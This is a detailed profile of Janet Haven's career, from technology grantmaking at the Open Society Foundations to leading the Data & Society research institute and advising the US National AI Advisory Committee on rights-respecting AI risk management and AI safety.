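# Janet Haven: career from the Open Society Foundations to the leadership of Data & Society

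## From Central European start-ups to grantmaking at the Open Society Foundations

Janet Haven is the executive director of Data & Society, an independent non-profit research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-centric technology and artificial intelligence. The technology researcher danah boyd founded the institute and launched it publicly in 2014. Its staff call their work sociotechnical research, meaning that they study a technology together with the people, institutions and work practices around it. A sociotechnical study of hiring software, for example, would include the recruiters who use its scores and the applicants it scores, because nobody can predict its effects on either group from its technical properties alone. Haven came to this field from philanthropy. She spent fourteen years at the Open Society Foundations (OSF), George Soros's international grantmaking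 network, which was called the Open Society Institute (OSI) until 2010.

The main dates of her career come from Data & Society's *Janet Haven*, the institute's staff biography, and from an interview she gave to ACM (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for people in computing:

- Late 1990s: technology start-ups in Central Europe.
- 2002 to January 2016: the OSF Information Program, at first in Budapest.
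- February 2016: director of programs at Data & Society, a new post according to Data & Society's *Welcoming Janet Haven* (2016).
- September 2017: executive director, as Data & Society (2017) announced that month.
- 2022 to 2025: member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president and the National AI Initiative Office.
- 2024: expert adviser to the members of the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI.

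Haven has a bachelor's degree from Amherst College and a master's from the University of Virginia. After finishing college in the mid-1990s, she moved to Central Europe to see the expected political changes for herself. She worked in start-ups there during the boom at the end of the decade and took part in several acquisitions. By the early 2000s she was living in Budapest and, as she later told ACM, had begun to doubt that liberal democracy was inevitable there or anywhere else.

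### The Information Program

The programme Haven joined in 2002 was new. OSI had decided in November 2000 to merge three older programmes, for internet access, libraries and publishing. Darius Cuplinskas set out the plan for the merged programme in Open Society Institute's *Information Program Strategy 2001-2002* (2001), a discussion draft for the board. He budgeted $8 million for 2001, including $2.5 million for projects left over from the older programmes.

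In January 2009, the Open Society Institute's web page for the programme described its aim as a fairer distribution of knowledge and communications resources, through access to "content, tools, and networks". In the 2001 plan, the main content project was a buying consortium through which close to 2,000 libraries and other public institutions in 39 countries negotiated jointly for journals that most of them could not have afforded alone. Tools meant cheap software for non-profits, and networks meant linking campaigners who worked on the same issue in different countries. The programme also worked on policy. By 2008, according to the Open Society Institute's *Soros Foundations Network Report 2008* (2009), it was helping a coalition press the World Intellectual Property Organization for copyright exemptions that would serve poor countries and visually impaired readers. The programme also paid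 for informal meetings of activists and technologists in Central Asia, the Baltics and the Caucasus.

A programme officer at such a foundation decides which problems in a field deserve money, which groups could address them, and on what terms to fund the work. The remit can be broad. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Human Rights, Evidence-based Policymaking, and Donor Support for Technology Innovation* (2010), the notice for a talk by Haven's colleague Elizabeth Eagen, Eagen covered Russia, Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan for OSI's human rights grants programme, and databases and information management for non-profits worldwide for the Information Program. Cuplinskas wanted each project either to change something structural and then end, which required an exit strategy in the proposal, or to become self-financing, which required a business plan. He ruled out OSI as the sole or main funder of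 software and internet infrastructure.

The clearest example of how projects were chosen is a joint scheme with mySociety, a British organisation that runs civic websites. In mySociety's *Call for Proposals Launched* (2009), the two organisations offered to fund and mentor up to ten transparency websites in Central and Eastern Europe. They would meet once a month for four months to pick from the proposals received so far. Regional OSI staff could advise on local conditions, and the selectors promised to consider public comments on each idea closely. They would discuss budgets only after shortlisting a project. Applicants did not need to belong to an established organisation, but those who already had good programmers stood a better chance.

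Haven's own rank is less clear. OSF's author note to her *Preserving Open Society in a World Run by Algorithms* lists her as associate program director until January 2016. It is unclear when she took up that post and what titles she held before it. Later biographies describe a larger role. The one on the website of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, describes her as "leading a global grantmaking program" on technology, accountability and human rights. But the credits of *Mapping Digital Media*, a series of reports that OSF published under its post-2010 name, list Cuplinskas as director of the Information Program. So "leading" probably refers to a body of grants within the programme, or to a share in running it.

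### Strategy before tools

In March 2013, Friedhelm Weinberg interviewed Haven for HURIDOCS about how she thought about this work. HURIDOCS, which OSF funded, is a Geneva-based organisation that helps human rights groups manage their information. In the interview, *It's a long process, but a worthwhile pursuit*, Weinberg introduced her as someone who had worked on the problem for almost a decade, which would mean she started a year or two after joining OSF.

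New technology had given human rights and transparency groups many more ways to create and use information, but the groups with the passion to change things generally lacked the skills to exploit it. To narrow this gap, Haven's programme funded specialist organisations that could pass their expertise to many others, so that a single grant reached further than its recipient. It also wrote down its assumptions about the effects of technology and data, then looked for projects that would test them.

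Haven's example of the specialist organisation was HURIDOCS. She said that a human rights group that realises it needs technical help usually starts with the technology, either wanting a database or having already built one. HURIDOCS would help the group build a good one, but would first ask what it was for. Haven thought starting with the technology was wasteful because donors all over the world pay groups to monitor abuses and collect testimony, but the groups struggle to use the results even for the current project. Since nobody recorded the material in a reusable form, it is then lost to the group, to others working on the same issue and to the public.

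The reports of the grantee, HURIDOCS, show the alternative in practice. According to its *Annual Report 2010*, staff spent nearly a year finding out what a set of non-profits needed before they began, in December 2010, to write Casebox, a system for managing legal cases, with a first version for the Committee against Torture in Russia. HURIDOCS's *Annual Report 2013* describes another of its products, OpenEvSys, as a free database in which a group can record violations, attach the documents, look up the history of a victim or perpetrator, and search for patterns of abuse. Casebox's users in 2013 included a women's legal aid centre in Palestine and OSF's own legal arm, the Open Society Justice Initiative.

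OSI gave HURIDOCS institutional funding, which supports an organisation as a whole rather than a single project. This mattered because a $26,000 loss had made 2009 a difficult year for HURIDOCS. It also suited Haven's argument, since a year spent asking clients what they need is hard to justify to a donor who is paying for a piece of software.

On the second method, testing assumptions, Haven had questions and few results. She asked whether one could identify fields in which access to data measurably strengthened advocates' case, and whether the whole sector would become more persuasive if organisations working on the same issue pooled their data. For example, if ten groups each hold eviction records for their own city, none can show a national pattern alone, but together they perhaps could. Pooling requires common formats and a good deal of trust, however, and Haven did not claim to know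 that it worked. When Weinberg pressed her for the answer, she candidly called it a work in progress and said that technology easily gets ahead of questions about impact and strategy. After about a decade of this grantmaking, she had no measured effect to offer him.

The programme and the Omidyar Network funded a three-month survey by Rising Voices of online transparency projects in six regions of the world. Both funders intended to use the findings to guide their later grants.

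A grantee is unlikely to challenge its funder in an interview, but Haven's view has some outside support. In *Human Rights and Technology*, Guberek and Silva (2014) surveyed the field and advised donors to settle an organisation's goals and information needs before thinking about technology. They described technology as an amplifier of people and organisations, and warned donors against formulaic technical solutions. The study's independence is debatable, because OSF was one of five foundations that commissioned it and the authors chose interviewees from the foundations' suggestions. The findings may therefore partly reflect the donors' own opinions.

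Haven was not alone in this approach. Cuplinskas had written in the 2001 strategy, a year before Haven arrived, that the programme's mission was social and that technology was one tool among several. In a 2010 talk at Stanford, Eagen started from the same shortage of skills and systems and asked what the "appropriate technology" would be. The 2013 interview adds an emphasis on testing and a frank acknowledgement of how little anyone had tested. Haven may have brought some of her caution from the start-ups. She told Weinberg that her time with gaming and software companies had taught her how hard it is to design technology that people want to use and that meets their needs.

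### From a tool of governance to a thing to govern

Ten years later, Haven told ACM that her focus had changed while she was at OSF. At first, she supported advocates, researchers and non-profits who used technology to strengthen democratic practice, open up controlled media and defend the rule of law. As the harms of data-centric technology became more visible, she came to see it as "a societal product that itself needed to be governed".

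The earlier half of that account fits two Open Society Foundations publications that the programme funded. It paid the Tactical Technology Collective to write the *eRider Starter Kit*, a guide for roving advisers who help small non-profits with their technology. The guide drew on work with 400 organisations in more than 15 countries. The programme also supported *Visualizing Information for Advocacy*, a booklet that teaches campaigners to present data well. Both publications treat technology as a useful tool that activists should learn to use better.

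The programme was already concerned with governance in 2001, however, so its history was not a simple move from tools to governance. Its strategy that year included a policy budget of $1 million, and one of its three purposes was to protect data rights and civil liberties online. In it, Cuplinskas warned that anyone able to combine medical, financial and telephone records into a profile of a person had a new means of manipulation and intimidation. He also described OSI as the largest supporter of "internet rights" advocacy internationally. In 2008 the programme helped to create the Global Network Initiative, which brought companies and human rights groups together to protect the rights of technology users. Haven herself said in 2013 that her programme did information policy and hands-on work with data side by side. Her account makes more sense as a description of her own shifting focus.

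The best evidence from the time that it did go there is OSF's "Quantified Society" work of 2015. OSF used the phrase for the mass collection of data about people and its use by companies and public bodies to make inferences and decisions about them. *Life in a Quantified Society*, an OSF explainer for general readers, gives the example of a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects because of the group his data place him in, without anyone considering him as an individual. OSF objected partly because of bias and partly because of the lack of redress. People in an open society expect to learn how someone reached a decision about them, and to have someone answer for it if it was wrong. When the algorithm is a company's secret, they may not even know who decided.

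In February 2015 OSF, the Ford Foundation and the Media Democracy Fund invited researchers, journalists and activists outside North America to investigate such systems. Haven wrote the article presenting the 12 projects they selected, which were spread across 10 countries and shared $270,000. The Panoptykon Foundation in Poland would study how an algorithm sorted the country's 1.8 million unemployed into categories and distributed help accordingly. Fundación Vía Libre would look at how Buenos Aires assigned children to public schools, and Privacy International would examine what the City of London and its contractor learned about people who used the free public Wi-Fi.

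These were small research grants meant to find out what was happening. In the article, Haven wrote that many of the harms fell outside existing data protection law and the reach of regulators, and that ethical frameworks for a quantified world were "rare to nonexistent", but she did not propose a law or a regulator. This is recognisably the position she described to ACM eight years later, so she was not reading it back into her past. OSF had also joined the Knight Foundation and Data & Society, her next employer, in a competition for ideas. Open Society Foundations' *How Can We Make Data Work for Individuals and Communities?*, which introduced the competition, gave about equal room to the benefits and dangers of data. When Data & Society announced in January 2016 that it had hired Haven, the only OSF work it singled out was on the quantified society.

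### Her part in shaping the field

Data & Society credits Haven with "a substantial role in shaping the emerging international field focused on technology and accountability" during her OSF years, but this is an employer's description of its own director. The same is true of the praise from boyd and board member Anil Dash in the 2017 announcement, and most of that praise concerns her work after she joined Data & Society.

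The claim holds up fairly well for the programme. It was funding internet rights groups before 2002, supported HURIDOCS and Tactical Tech when both were building methods that other groups could copy, and funded research on algorithmic decisions in countries where, by Haven's account, people were only beginning to examine them. OSF was one funder among several, and Guberek and Silva were still calling the movement for rights in the digital world "nascent" in 2014. But in a field that young, a funder that has been active for more than a decade has a good deal of influence over who gets to work in it.

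Haven's own share of this work is hard to establish, because OSF and its grantees generally credit the programme with these grants and do not name the officer responsible. When they do name someone, it is sometimes a colleague. Stanford PACS's biography *Elizabeth Eagen* credits Eagen, who worked with Haven, with founding OSI's Human Rights Data Initiative, which addressed the shortage of data skills that Haven talked about in 2013, and with running a grant portfolio on emerging technology for evidence and advocacy. Cuplinskas wrote the strategy and directed the programme. Haven can safely be credited only with a senior post by the end, a clear public argument about how donors should fund technology, and a visible part in the Quantified Society call. She probably did more, since an associate director with fourteen years in a programme will have had a say in many grants that do not carry her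 name. But the evidence for her employer's claim includes no outside assessment of her grantmaking, and she told ACM only that she had focused on "supporting" the field.

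## Leading Data & Society since 2017

Haven became director of programs in February 2016, and her role later expanded to director of programs and strategy. The institute named her executive director on 12 September 2017. Some accounts date the appointment to about 2019, but Data & Society's notice confirms the 2017 date. ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute*, which reproduces the main figures from the institute's tax filings, also lists her as executive director from the year ending May 2018.

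She still leads the institute. She signed the opening letter of its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and its staff page listed her under the same title in June 2026. The events page for boyd's *Data Are Made, Not Found*, a book on the US census, lists a Data & Society discussion with Haven on 23 September 2026.

### The handover from danah boyd

In 2017 Haven took over running the institute, while boyd stayed on as president and focused on governance, outreach and new research opportunities. boyd took no pay from the institute and drew her salary from Microsoft Research, where she had worked since 2009.

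boyd then withdrew in stages. In August 2022 she told ACM that she no longer did day-to-day work at the institute, having decided a few years earlier to go back to research. According to the tax filings, she gave up the board presidency that same month. Data & Society (2022) announced the change on 4 October, with Charlton McIlwain, a vice provost at New York University, as her successor. boyd left the board when her term ended in March 2023 and became an adviser. By September 2026, when Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, interviewed her, she was a professor at Cornell.

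For her first five years as director, Haven answered to a board led by Data & Society's founder. Of the board's five members in 2017–18, only Catherine Bracy, who runs the TechEquity Collaborative in California, was still listed as a member in the 2025 annual report.

### From informing debate to taking positions

When she was appointed, Haven said she wanted to test the hype about new technology against empirical evidence and bring values such as privacy and fairness into its development. Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018*, the first under her, developed this into the aim of having policymakers, companies, journalists and civil society use the institute's findings in their decisions. The institute was to base its research questions on the situation of people whom technology might harm.

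An early example is *Beyond Disruption*, a report based on interviews with more than 100 domestic workers and ride-hail drivers who find work through apps in large US cities. The New York City Mayor's Office of Economic Opportunity shared the report. A more recent example is the institute's study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. In December 2025, while the study was still under way, four researchers used it in a comment to the Food and Drug Administration on how the agency should treat such products.

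The institute has also become more willing to take sides. According to the grant list in MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*, the foundation, one of the institute's main funders, gave it a grant in 2016 on the understanding that it did not take "a particular position on the issues it researches" and worked to make debates better informed. In its 2017–18 annual report, the institute still offered technology companies, along with everyone else, a "supportive network and platform". In 2024 it endorsed a bill, the AI Environmental Impacts Act, which it called an unusual move. In its 2025 annual report, it described itself as a "research and policy organization" that aims to shift power away from the technology industry and "tech oligarchs".

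This is a considerable change for a research institute. It seems fair to attribute it to Haven, who has led the institute for most of the period and publicly endorses the new language, though the growth of the industry and the politics of 2025 presumably contributed too.

### Money and staff

The institute's financial year ends in May. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the filings on ProPublica's page. "Pay" is executive compensation plus other salaries.

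| Year ending May | Revenue | Spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.90 | 3.69 | 1.32 |
| 2017 | 4.78 | 4.01 | 1.74 |
| 2018 | 7.18 | 5.15 | 2.84 |
| 2019 | 6.86 | 5.70 | 2.92 |
| 2020 | 6.46 | 5.68 | 3.32 |
| 2021 | 6.19 | 4.71 | 3.36 |
| 2022 | 3.29 | 5.25 | 3.43 |
| 2023 | 5.89 | 5.48 | 3.78 |
| 2024 | 5.86 | 5.94 | 4.07 |
| 2025 | 6.61 | 6.67 | 4.60 |

Data & Society's spending rose by 42% between 2017 and 2019, but by only 17% in the six years to 2025, which is less than inflation. Haven may not deserve all the credit for the early increase, since some of the grants for the 2018 financial year were probably already under discussion when she was appointed, three months into that year.

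Pay rose every year, from 43% of spending in 2017 to 69% in 2025. It is the closest substitute for an annual staff count. The institute said it had "some forty people" on staff in October 2022, and its 2025 annual report lists 46 staff and researchers, including Haven.

The fall in revenue in 2022 was probably less serious than it looks, because the institute counts a grant as revenue when a donor makes an unconditional promise, even if some of the money will arrive years later. A three-year grant, such as the $900,000 that MacArthur awarded in 2020, can therefore raise revenue in one year and leave it lower in the next two. Still, the institute spent almost $2 million more than it took in during 2022. The federal government also helped by forgiving most of the institute's $1.37 million in pandemic loans over 2021 and 2022, according to the notes to Data & Society's *Financial Statements*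 (2026).

The same accounts show some signs of more recent financial pressure. In the year to May 2025, the institute's cash fell from $7.7 million to $5.1 million, while the money donors had promised but not yet paid rose from $2.5 million to $4.9 million. Its reserves free of donor restrictions fell by $2 million.

### New posts and changing programmes

Haven added a layer of senior management. The institute created the post of managing director for Ania Calderon, who had run the Open Data Charter, an organisation that works with governments on publishing data. Calderon was to lead strategic planning and oversee engagement in what Data & Society called a "newly remote-first organization". In 2017–18 the institute had hosted more than 850 guests at talks and other events, many of them at its New York headquarters. By 2024–25 it was spending about $75,000 on office, storage and meeting space,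 roughly 1% of its budget.

A policy director, Brian Chen, first appears among the best-paid staff in the filing for the year ending May 2024. The institute had listed policy engagement among its areas of work by October 2022, so the policy team is probably older than that title. In 2025 the team's work included a series of briefs on "myths of AI", covering subjects such as government efficiency and data centres, and a written statement to the House Oversight Committee about the government's use of AI.

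In May 2025, David Melendez became Data & Society's first chief development officer, in charge of fundraising (Data & Society, 2025). He is not among the 46 people listed in the 2025 annual report, published in April 2026, so he may not have stayed long.

Data & Society's research programmes have changed since 2017. In 2017–18 there were four tracks: media manipulation, labour, health data, and the social effects of AI. The MacArthur Foundation still listed media manipulation in 2020 but no longer did by 2024, when it named a programme on how marginalised groups build trust online and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, which brings government decision-makers together with academics. Work on climate and data centres came later. The labour programme, now called Labor Futures, has lasted throughout Haven's time as director.

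The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, led by the researcher Meg Young, ran pilots of algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation studies whom a system may harm, ideally before using it. Lawmakers and advocates often call for these assessments, but there is little agreement on how to carry them out. One pilot took place in San José, California, and in 2025 the lab published a toolkit and an account of what it had learned. The institute had $114,246 set aside for the lab in May 2024 and nothing a year later, which suggests that the original grant had ended.

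### How labour research reached a federal agency

The best-documented case of the institute's research entering government policy concerns "algorithmic management", the use of software to direct workers based on data gathered by monitoring them. Such software may assign shifts, set the pace of work or flag slow employees for discipline. In February 2019 two of the institute's researchers, Mateescu and Nguyen, published a short explainer that defined the term and reviewed the practice's effects in retail, services, delivery and logistics. They argued that algorithmic management gave employers more control while making their decisions harder for workers to see.

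On 31 October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), used that definition in a memo to the agency's regional offices, *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022). The NLRB enforces the right of private-sector workers to organise, and its general counsel decides which cases to prosecute. Abruzzo quoted the explainer in her first footnote and named both researchers and the institute.

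Abruzzo's concern was that constant monitoring could stop workers from organising before they began. Under existing law an employer already broke the rules by, say, installing cameras in response to a union campaign. She wanted the board to go further, and proposed a test with several steps:

1. The board would presume a violation if an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organising.
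2. The employer could answer that the practices met a legitimate business need which less harmful means could not meet.
3. The board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights.
4. Even an employer who won at this stage would have to tell employees what technology it used, why, and what it did with the data, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

Abruzzo's test would have required an employer to justify a warehouse system that tracked workers by badge and set a pace that left them no time to talk. This would have applied even if the employer had no union in mind when it bought the system, because workers could hardly discuss pay or a union without being seen.

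The institute supplied the vocabulary for Abruzzo's memo, but she drew her evidence and legal reasoning from earlier NLRB cases, law journal articles and reports from other bodies, such as the UC Berkeley Labor Center. A clear definition is useful to an official who wants to regulate something new, but she could probably have written much the same memo without this one. Credit for the definition belongs first to Mateescu and Nguyen. Haven was running the institute when they published it, but there is no sign that she worked on the text or helped get it to the NLRB.

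In its June 2023 *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information*, Data & Society urged three White House offices to coordinate protections against invasive and unlawful monitoring of workers.

Abruzzo's test never became law. Memos of this kind are not binding, as Steptoe & Johnson's *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rolls Back Biden-Era Guidance Memos* notes, but employers can learn from them what the agency intends to prosecute. Mignucci (2025), in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, still described the test as a proposal and explained that such surveillance escaped the existing rules because it had become too common to count as "out of the ordinary". The new acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the memo and many others on 14 February 2025 (National Law Review). He blamed an unsustainable backlog of cases, according to the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain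 General Counsel Memoranda*. The policy had lasted a little over two years, after the research took more than three and a half years to reach the agency.

### AI Civics

Data & Society launched AI Civics, its newest programme, for the public on 9 February 2026. The launch essay, *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), contrasts the programme with "AI literacy", the training in AI tools that employers, schools and the Trump administration were promoting. It argues that AI literacy has no agreed definition and makes individuals responsible for keeping up with a labour market they do not control. This argument is based partly on the work of Anuli Akanegbu, a researcher at the institute who had studied workforce training for Black workers in Atlanta.

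AI Civics is meant to teach people how decisions about AI are made and how to take part in them, as a civics course does for government. Local bodies make many of these decisions. A parent who objects to a classroom chatbot, for instance, would need to know how the school district buys software and when the public can comment. Residents worried about a data centre would need to understand the permit process.

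The institute plans to write these materials with partner organisations, tailoring each to a particular place and group of people, and is looking for partners through 2029. It will release everything under Creative Commons licences for others to reuse, and will run free webinars and workshops for trainers. According to Data & Society's *AI Civics*, the first partner is the Digital Public Library of America and the funder is Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies.

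The institute bases its claim of public demand largely on feedback from four events it held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. Audience members were anxious about AI, even when they used it, and many wanted practical ways to act. People who attend a talk on the social effects of AI are likely to be more worried and more civic-minded than most, so their feedback is weak evidence about the country as a whole. The events are better evidence that libraries can attract an audience for the subject. It is not yet known whether the courses will change any local decisions.

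### Funding and independence

Critics say that the institute leans left and, separately, that its funders shape its work. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, makes the first charge directly and hints at the second. Its profile *Data & Society* calls the institute "left-of-center", accuses it of promoting censorship of online speech, and lists the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations among its "left-leaning" supporters.

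The critics have a point about Data & Society's political leaning, whether or not the charge of censorship is fair. The organisation wants to take power from "tech oligarchs" and calls equity an organising principle, so it is not neutral, and it does not claim to be. InfluenceWatch's own evidence is weaker. Its case on speech relies on an essay and a report from the first half of 2017, before Haven became director, and much of the rest consists of panel and podcast titles.

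The profile gives no example of a funder changing a finding, but there are still reasons to ask whether funders have influence. Microsoft paid for the institute's founding in 2013 and gave its last grant in 2017, and boyd remained on Microsoft's staff throughout her time as board president. OSF, Haven's former employer, is still a supporter, as is Ford. Most importantly, three donors, unnamed in the accounts, provided about 64% of the institute's revenue in the year to May 2025, up from 46% the year before. Losing any one of them could hurt the institute, so a director might consider their preferences even without being told to.

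Data & Society's reply is in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). The institute publishes its tax filings, audited accounts and a list of donations above $10,000. Since January 2020, under Haven, it has also had a gift acceptance policy. It checks each potential donor's reputation, values and conditions, and turns down money that might appear to influence its work. It refuses anonymous gifts but says it respects donors' wishes to stay anonymous to the public, which is in some tension with its promise of disclosure.

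MacArthur gave the institute about $4.8 million between 2014 and 2024. Of this, $3.3 million was general support, the kind of funding that Haven's programme at OSF had given HURIDOCS. General support offers some further protection from funders' influence because it gives them less say over individual projects, though they can still decline to renew a grant.

These rules reasonably address concerns about corporate influence. They do much less to address political leaning, and may reinforce it, because the institute requires donors to share its values and asks about their commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. A conservative foundation would be unlikely to apply or to meet these criteria.

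## Advising the US government and other bodies

While running Data & Society, Haven spent three years as an unpaid adviser to the US government. She was one of the first members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Congress provided for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The law gives it 13 subjects to cover, including US competitiveness, progress towards artificial general intelligence, and whether federal AI policy takes enough account of ethics, safety and legal rights. Its reports go to Congress, the president and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI from the White House. The committee cannot make rules, and its advice is not binding.

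The Department of Commerce asked for nominations to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in September 2021 and received 487 by the October deadline, according to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). The Commerce Secretary chose the members in consultation with other senior officials, including the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense. Candidates had to disclose their finances, pass a security and conflict-of-interest review, and certify that they were not registered lobbyists. Haven was appointed for three years on 14 April 2022. In Data & Society's announcement (2022), she said she hoped to help build a policy agenda "that ensures meaningful democratic control over artificial intelligence".

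Industry had the most seats. On the U.S. Department of Commerce's list, 12 of the 27 members worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic, and another ran BSA, a trade association for software companies. Seven were academics and six, including Haven, came from non-profits. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, was the only member from organised labour. The companies' interests differed, since a few of the smaller ones sold tools for managing the risks of AI. But the committee meant its first report to present a consensus, so Haven could presumably include little that the industry members firmly opposed.

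### The first-year report and its critics

The report came out in May 2023 with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Most of the actions concerned the government's own organisation, such as filling vacant posts, naming a senior AI official in each agency and training civil servants. The main recommendation for controlling AI itself was to adopt the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had published this voluntary guide in January 2023 to help organisations find and manage the harms an AI system might cause. The committee wanted an executive order requiring at least three agencies to try it and report back within a year.

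Members could add personal statements to the report. Seven appeared, and only one was critical of the report. Haven wrote that statement with Ballantyne; Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the algorithmic risk company Vera; and Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School. Data & Society had already published their text on 24 April, from the public draft.

Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Member Perspective*, welcomed many of the recommendations as useful for immediate needs. They were also pleased that the report cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles that the White House science office had issued in October 2022. But they had wanted a rights framework like the Blueprint to anchor all of the committee's work, and they called the references to it "insufficient". They gave two main reasons:

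- AI changes quickly, so a list of immediate steps will date, and the committee needed core values that would hold up as the technology changed.
- AI companies had amassed so much money, data, computing power and talent that action by agencies and executive orders would not be enough. Congress had to legislate, starting with data privacy. After that, the country would need audits and impact assessments in which the public took part, with redress for people whom AI had harmed.

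Other members' statements had a different focus. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, described IBM's support for "risk-based" regulation, which balances AI's potential against its risks. Victoria Espinel of BSA, who chaired the working group on trustworthy AI to which Haven and O'Sullivan belonged, promoted the AI RMF.

The full report went further toward what the four wanted than the word "insufficient" suggests. Its introduction lists core beliefs that closely follow the Blueprint's five principles without naming it: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice that an automated system is in use, and recourse to a human. The committee also backed at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department's civil rights work on AI. It asked whether investigators of algorithmic discrimination should have the power to demand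 documents from companies, as antitrust investigators already do. It did not put rights ahead of "corporate concerns", as the four had asked, or call on Congress to pass a privacy law. Elsewhere, the report mentions the Blueprint mainly as one of several tools for a proposed Chief Responsible AI Officer.

The four also wanted the committee to cover policing, the algorithmic management of low-paid workers, and the effects of human-like AI systems in areas such as care work and housing. They asked for much more public debate, including about the members' own disagreements. The committee later did some of this. It held three public meetings in its first year and nearly one a month in its second, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), and in June 2023 it heard from civil rights groups and trade unions. Its law enforcement subcommittee began work that August. It is unclear how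 much the four influenced these changes, because the subcommittee's members had been in place since April and the committee attributed its faster pace to the speed of events in AI.

### Money for sociotechnical research

In its first-year report, the committee called for "broad, substantial investments" in sociotechnical research, the kind that Haven's organization, Data & Society, does. It argued that such research should examine whether a technology is a suitable answer to a problem, and compare it with other technologies and non-technical alternatives. For instance, a benefits office considering software to detect fraud would also look at whether simpler forms would prevent more errors.

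The committee found that the government had no system for identifying sociotechnical research within its AI funding, and so did not know how much of this research it was funding. It wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund better methods, and NIST to build them into its testing of AI, with measures that were clear, repeatable and not too burdensome. It also wanted the National AI Initiative Office to support research on turning the findings into policy. It listed new kinds of harm to society from automation, "including existential risks", among the subjects for study.

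Haven belonged to the research and development working group, and the recommendation appears under that group's theme, so she probably contributed to it. The report does not name the drafters. Her institute also stood to benefit, because the committee wanted the money to reach research organisations outside universities. Such interests were common on the committee. For example, it had members from NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft, and it recommended a national pool of computing power for researchers.

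### A rights test for the NIST framework

Later in 2023, the four critics formed the Working Group on Rights-Respecting AI, with Haven and O'Sullivan as co-chairs. They accepted the AI RMF and tried to build civil rights into it, and no longer asked the committee to replace its approach.

Their proposal, which the committee discussed on 12 September 2023 and NIST's list of publications dates to October, was "non-decisional". It explained ideas without making formal recommendations, and a disclaimer on the first page stated that it did not represent the views of the full committee. Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, made their argument in three steps:

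1. The committee had already recommended that the federal government adopt the AI RMF.
2. The AI RMF does not lay down how much risk is acceptable. Each organisation has to set its own "risk tolerance" for each use, and should stop using a system whose risks are unacceptable until it can manage them. A government that adopts the framework must therefore decide what it will tolerate, just as a company must.
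3. The government is not as free as a company in making that decision. Civil rights have been part of US citizenship since the Civil Rights Act of 1866, and the Fourteenth Amendment and later laws oblige the federal government to protect them. It must honour that obligation when it decides which risks are unacceptable.

Suppose a housing agency is considering software that screens applicants in half the time but wrongly rejects more Black applicants than white ones. Under the AI RMF alone, the agency could conclude that the time saved was worth the errors. Under the four members' argument, it could not, because protecting applicants from racial discrimination is a duty the agency may not give up to save time.

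The full committee soon turned the idea into formal advice. In *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), issued in October, NAIAC recommended that agencies whose work involves civil rights put those rights first when setting their risk tolerance. They could use the best available technology to reduce the risk of a violation, and if that was not enough, they could decide against using AI. Agencies should also define algorithmic discrimination in their own field, with examples. Regulators would need the staff and technical skill to investigate it, perhaps in specialised offices like the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology.

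Haven co-chaired a group of four on a committee dominated by other interests, and within weeks the committee endorsed the group's central point. This is the best evidence of her influence there. In its second-year report, NAIAC described the September paper as a precursor to the October recommendations.

The endorsement was easier to get, though, because the committee asked for much less than the four had in April. The law already forbade federal agencies to discriminate by race, whatever software they used. Only the definitions and the investigators were new. The committee set no threshold for unacceptable risk, leaving each agency to choose an "appropriate level". It recommended nothing on privacy legislation or public audits.

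### Existential risk and AI safety

In the same month, NAIAC published *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement on the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The committee said that arguments about this risk should not distract from addressing AI's existing risks, or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society". It did not deny that the risk exists. In August it had heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who take the risk seriously, and in October it also published findings on possible future dangers, including catastrophes.

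The first sentence is close to what Haven has argued in her own articles, but the statement lists no authors and there is no evidence that she helped draft it. The second sentence would have appealed to the members from industry at least as much as to her.

NAIAC's *AI Safety*, a set of findings and recommendations from May 2024, lists Haven among its six contributors. A quorum of the committee approved it. The contributors drew on two panels held that March with 15 experts, including Tamara Kneese of Data & Society.

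The committee's first finding was that safety depends on the people and organisations around an AI system as well as on the system itself. It cited the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Chernobyl disaster as failures in which bureaucracy and human decisions mattered alongside engineering. An AI system can also do harm without a technical error, for example when a criminal uses a language model to write convincing phishing emails.

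The committee also found that the science was immature. Safety made up about 2% of AI research and, based on what the experts knew in early 2024, the evidence for catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative". According to research the committee cited, 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system could do rather than how people used it or how it affected society.

The committee recommended that the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST cover both near-term and long-term risks, and both simple decision systems and the most advanced models. It warned against focusing on one kind of risk at the expense of others. This was a compromise that people on either side of the argument over existential risk could accept. The committee also again asked for funding for sociotechnical research, this time for testing methods.

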